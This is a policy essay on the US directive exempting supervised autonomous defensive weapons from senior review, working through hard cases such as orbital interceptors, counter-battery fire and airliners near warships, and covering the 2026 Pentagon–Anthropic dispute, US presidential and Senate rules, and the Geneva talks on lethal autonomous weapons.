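The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is looser. It still requires supervision and materiel targets, but it doesn't mention local defence, time-critical attacks or saturation. It's hard to see why protecting a machine should need fewer conditions than protecting a crew. Suppose an uncrewed boat is following a foreign fleet and a crewed helicopter comes close to inspect it. An automatic gun defending the boat could be exempt even though it would endanger the helicopter's crew to protect an empty boat, and there may be several minutes to decide.

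### Approving a weapon and approving a shot

Paragraph 1.2.d covers the approval of a weapon, usually long before anyone fires it, and does not determine who approves each shot. An exempt system still needs realistic tests, a legal review, trained operators and controls they can understand, and officials must document why it is exempt. An autonomous weapon that passes the senior review may later fire without anyone approving the individual target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit such weapons. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need, though a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

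The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human in the loop either. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level differs between weapons and situations. The judgment can be about when, where and why to use a weapon, so a captain exercises it by switching Phalanx to automatic as missiles approach.

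Pentagon officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. One told reporters that autonomous systems have always had a person in the loop under the directive, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive contains no such statement, and it defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that can fire without further operator input.

The directive largely omits the part of Talbert's rule that slows attacks. The cruise missiles that hit the school in Minab flew to a target people had selected, so the directive would class them as semi-autonomous and require no senior review. The software that helped prepare the target list is not a weapon system, so the directive does not cover it. Friction in planned strikes has to come from targeting doctrine, the rules of engagement and the legal duty to take precautions.

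CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the directive to software that directs weapons. This would close a gap, because a program that assigned targets to a thousand simple drones would be making the important decisions, whatever each drone could do alone. But the proposal covers only software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It would not address the triage trap, because it would exclude a program that recommends 1,000 targets for people to approve in a day.

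It is also unclear which weapons count as semi-autonomous. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as any tank of a certain model. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a formation that aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, whose tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. At 30 km/h, each tank could be anywhere within 10 km of its old position, an area of about 314 square kilometres. If the drones search that whole area for tanks, they are in effect attacking a class of object, and the commander's original choice does little to determine which tanks they find.

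### Hard cases

**Interceptors in orbit.** Golden Dome, President Trump's plan for a missile shield over the United States, includes interceptors in space that would hit a long-range missile during its boost phase, the three to five minutes when its engines are burning. Later, the missile can release warheads and decoys, which are harder to stop. Suppose the engines burn for 180 seconds. If satellites need 50 seconds to detect the missile and work out its course, and the nearest interceptor needs 110 seconds to reach it, that leaves 20 seconds to decide whether to fire.

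In those 20 seconds, a rocket carrying a satellite or astronauts may look much like a missile. In January 1995, a Norwegian research rocket set off a Russian alert that reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, although Norway had announced the launch beforehand. Suppose there are 300 peaceful space launches a year, which is roughly the recent number, and the software mistakes one in 1,000 for an attack. A shield left permanently on automatic would fire at a peaceful rocket about once every three years. If leaders allowed automatic fire only during crises, for a total of ten days a year, it would happen about once in 120 years. (This assumes that the software does as well in a crisis as at other times, and that other countries keep launching.)

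Interceptors could also launch quickly, before leaders decide whether to destroy the target. If an interceptor that takes 110 seconds to arrive can receive an order to miss, leaders have most of that time to check whether the rocket came from a known spaceport and matches an announced launch. Mistakenly firing at a crewed rocket would then usually waste an interceptor instead of killing astronauts. The communications link would have to work under attack, and an enemy who learned to imitate the order could disable the defence.

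Boost-phase interception can also endanger countries outside the war. If the interceptor destroys the engine but not the warhead, the warhead may fall short of its target and land in one of them.

Defending a whole country is hard to describe as "local defence" of an installation, so an automatic rocket-defence system that does this should need senior review. But if an operator selects each rocket to intercept, the system is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, even if the operator has only 20 seconds and relies entirely on what the software shows. The directive would therefore allow a less demanding review for the version with a hurried operator, whose judgment may add almost nothing.

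A mobile launcher that is about to fire may leave as little time as one that is about to drive away. If missed, the first may kill people within minutes, while the second will be harder to find tomorrow. A staff should therefore accept weaker evidence for striking the first. Suppose a launcher will stay where it is for ten minutes, software needs one minute to identify it and a weapon needs six to arrive. A person then has three minutes, which is enough to look at live video and call a commander. Software helps here mainly by speeding up the search, as it would have with the Scuds in 1991.

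Destroying a launcher does not intercept an attack in the ordinary sense, even if it prevents one, so paragraph 1.2.d should not cover an automatic strike on it. Such a strike can also carry much more political risk than the target's size would suggest. China's DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or nuclear warhead, so Chinese leaders could see an American attack on its launchers as the start of an attempt to destroy their nuclear forces. Someone senior should therefore decide beforehand whether such launchers are targets.

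**Counter-battery fire.** When artillery shells a base, radar can trace the shells back to the gun within seconds. The gun's crew often fires a few rounds and leaves. If the gun stays for two minutes, the radar needs ten seconds, and the return shells fly for a minute, the base has 50 seconds to decide whether to fire back. The same radar can guide a gun that shoots down the incoming shells. That gun would fit the exemption, but automatic return fire would not, because it attacks people and whatever is near them instead of the shells.

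The gun may be next to a school. In January 2009, Israeli forces answering reported mortar fire hit the area beside a UN school in Jabalia, in Gaza, where families were sheltering, and killed more than 30 people. Nobody can investigate a neighbourhood in fifty seconds, but software can check the gun's position against a map of protected places almost at once. A force could allow quick return fire into areas it has checked that day and require a person to decide everywhere else. It would still have to keep the map accurate, which the American staff failed to do in Minab.

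**Crewed aircraft near a ship.** An airliner is an object and can count as a materiel target, so the exemption covers defences that could repeat the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655. Excluding everything that flies at an airliner's speed would help, but some anti-ship missiles fly at about that speed. A ship's crew could require human approval before firing on high, slow tracks near air routes, and allow automatic fire only at low, fast tracks out at sea.

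**Defences far from what they protect.** Suppose an uncrewed aircraft carrying interceptors patrols 300 km in front of an island base. A cruise missile travelling at 250 metres per second would pass the aircraft 20 minutes before reaching the base. The aircraft may have only 30 seconds to shoot, but other defences may get a shot during those 20 minutes. If the object might be an airliner, the aircraft can let it pass and send a warning. The time budget should run until the last point at which any defence could stop the attack, though a force has to allow for the possibility that later shots will miss.

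### Labels and features

The word "defensive" is a poor way to separate these cases, because governments also apply it to many attacks, including strikes on launchers deep inside another country. The same weapon can also serve for both defence and attack. The US Navy's SM-6 missile, for example, can shoot down aircraft and missiles and can also hit ships. Under the directive, a weapon's category can change with its use, and commanders must get specific approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that falls outside paragraph 1.2.d.

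People can also disagree about whether a weapon is "autonomous" while agreeing on what it hit. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya that could attack without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but according to Just Security, the manufacturer says that a human operator carries out strikes from start to finish.

The table sorts the cases by their features instead. The last column gives the most natural reading of paragraph 1.2.d for a supervised weapon that picks its own targets. For most of these cases, no official ruling is public.

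| Case | Time to harm | What the shot hits | Can anyone reverse it? | Place | Escalation risk | Exempt from senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile approaching a warship | Seconds to a minute or two | A missile | A wasted interceptor is replaceable | Near the ship | Low | Yes |
| Aircraft approaching a warship | Seconds to minutes, if hostile | Possibly hundreds of people | No | Near the ship | High if civilian or neutral | Yes |
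| Crewed helicopter near an uncrewed boat | Minutes, if hostile | A few people | No | Often international waters | High in peacetime | Yes |
| Rocket in its boost phase | 20 seconds to commit, up to half an hour to impact | A rocket, perhaps with a crew | Only if the interceptor can abort | Over another country | Very high | Probably not |
| Mobile launcher | Minutes to days | A vehicle and its crew | No | Enemy territory | High, above all if nuclear | No |
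| Gun shelling a base | Seconds until the next shells | A gun, its crew and neighbours | No | Often near homes | Low in open war, high in a border clash | No |
| Missile passing a distant patrol | Many minutes | A missile, if identified correctly | Others can shoot later | Possibly near another state | Moderate | Probably |

The exemption already depends on time, place and materiel. It leaves out whether people are aboard the object, whether anyone can call off the shot, and how another government might respond. Those omissions explain why two of the three clearly exempt cases in the table involve a serious risk to people.

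One useful test is whether a shot destroys only the object that is about to cause harm. Shooting down a missile passes this test, but attacking the launcher or gun does not, because the attacker must also be right about who is there and what they will do next. The test gives the wrong answer if an airliner is mistaken for a missile, so a force also needs to consider how likely it is that people are aboard.

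Features are harder to use than labels, however. Officials buying a weapon can't know whether an airliner will be near it in five years, and a crew under attack can't fill in a table. One feature may also favour speed while another favours delay, as when a gun that will kill soldiers within a minute stands beside a clinic. The best compromise is probably to use a broad category when approving a weapon, and write the features into the pre-set firing rules for a particular place and day. Staff who write those rules have time to think about air routes and neighbouring countries, even if the crew will not.

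### Pressure on the American rules

These rules came under pressure in 2026. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that on 9 January Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against it. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court.

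The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected leaders and commanders should decide how the country fights, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to withdraw a tool during a war. Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. Its restriction was stricter than US policy, which does not ban such weapons.

But "fully autonomous weapons" is a poor term for setting a limit in a contract. It could cover a gun that shoots down missiles, where speed saves lives, or exclude it because a sailor can stop it. It clearly excludes a model that helps rank targets for people to approve, which is the kind of work press reports attribute to Claude in the Iran war. Neither side's position in this part of the dispute would have protected the time Talbert wants for planned strikes.

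Trump took the government's side in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which the military depends. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum also calls for reliable and controllable AI systems, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

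Trump also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The update should ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", but the instructions do not mention human judgment. A system that fired automatically for a whole campaign on a commander's orders would respect the chain of command, so the phrase does not replace the existing requirement for human judgment.

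There was no public sign of an updated directive by early December. The Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it. The law requires it to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change and explain the reasons, so the committees may learn of a new version before the public does.

People disagree about how much the update matters. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that taking humans out of the kill chain would make it easier to go to war. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said that any policy could be outdated within six months and must account for what adversaries are doing. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the nine-country study of automation bias and was assigned to update the directive at the Pentagon in 2022, is less worried about the new revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still thinks Congress should write the human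 role into law.

The evidence about adversaries does not clearly support the urgency. CSIS states both that nobody has fielded a fully autonomous drone and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence as saying that Russia's V2U drone can find and attack targets without an operator. Even if this is right, it mostly concerns attack drones that have lost their radio link. Like the broader argument from competition, it gives little reason to hurry a strike on a fixed building.

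The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own rules on 10 June, as part of the annual defence bill. They would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the directive's review process into law. Weapons would have to keep records of how they selected targets and let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control. As Liang summarises them, the rules would allow Phalanx but would seem to rule out a weapon like the Russian Molniya, whose operators had no way to reach it.

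The Senate text would also create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could show how often a person's veto saves a friendly aircraft. But the office that would test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, so most of the stricter tests might never be carried out.

The committee would ban the use of AI or autonomy in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" of a nuclear weapon. It did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI in nuclear targeting as well, so software could still choose which targets a president sees, or rate a warning as 97% certain. The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. In mid-2026 it was still uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

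The Pentagon may also struggle to apply the rules it has. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey, published by GAO in October, of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Some projects were early-stage, and not all were weapons. The office that helps people follow the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

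The Pentagon is reorganising to field more of these weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous and robotic systems under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should reach initial capability by October 2027. The memo describes the command's mission in terms of scale, cost and adaptation. This does not directly weaken human control, but more types of weapon will need review while the review rules are changing.

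Britain's rules are similarly open to interpretation. Its 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can meet this requirement by supervising a weapon live or by setting limits beforehand, so they need not choose every target. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined. Dropping any requirement for human choice would have little effect on a ship's automatic defences, because the policy already permits them, but it would matter much more for attack weapons, where people usually have time to choose.

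### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a 1980 convention on weapons that cause excessive suffering or indiscriminate harm. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. At a review conference in November 2026, they agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons.

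The experts who will do this work have a mandate for 2027 and 2028, and in 2028 they will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty is "still open", according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews.

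Many states wanted more. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate based on the experts' draft. Anews reports that during the conference the coalition counted more than 95 that supported a treaty. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument. The figures measure different things, because a state can support negotiations without committing to a binding treaty.

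Austria, South Africa and Switzerland wanted negotiations. Austria argued in September that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. India preferred further deliberation, while France could accept a mandate to negotiate but was willing to look for a compromise.

The United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, though their positions differed. According to the transcript of the September preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. The American delegate praised the draft, asked for several more years of detailed work, and suggested expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law of war to these weapons.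 The American approach could produce useful technical standards, but it also postpones any obligation.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the others. In 2021 it proposed limiting the kinds of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and use where civilians are present, and requiring human supervision. These limits depend on how a weapon is used, so the ICRC doesn't need to decide whether the weapon is defensive. A gun that shoots down missiles over the open sea would probably comply, but a missile battery in automatic mode beside a busy air route might not.

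The experts' draft also avoids characterising weapons by their purpose. An earlier version, *Rolling text* (2025) by the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Shortly before the group adopted its final text by consensus on 4 September 2026, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, not on its designers' purpose or its primary function. An automatic United Nations transcript also records him saying that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose.

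Automatic missile defences are therefore not excluded just because they are defensive. A system falls within the characterisation if people load a profile such as "fast, low objects" and the system picks which ones to engage. The chair contrasted this with a particular formation that people have identified themselves. This distinction is close to the one the directive draws with "specific target group", and it leaves the case of the scattered tanks just as unclear.

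The text does not ban a weapon just by covering it. States agreed that the law of war applies to the weapons it covers and that people must exercise control and judgment to comply with that law. In March the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint. Italy understood the final text to let people exercise control directly or indirectly. Turkey said the text does not require constant direct control and permits autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits a person has authorised. On that reading, a ship's crew could load firing rules and leave Phalanx on automatic.

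Turkey's statement is its own interpretation. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, and Panama regretted that the report left out guidance on how to apply human judgment in practice. Negotiators could supply that guidance in the next two years of talks by setting conditions for letting a defence fire by itself, such as a cleared zone, a time limit and a working way to stop it. States that rely on such defences have good reason to help write those conditions, because a vague demand for human control could forbid weapons their sailors need or permit almost any weapon with a stop button.
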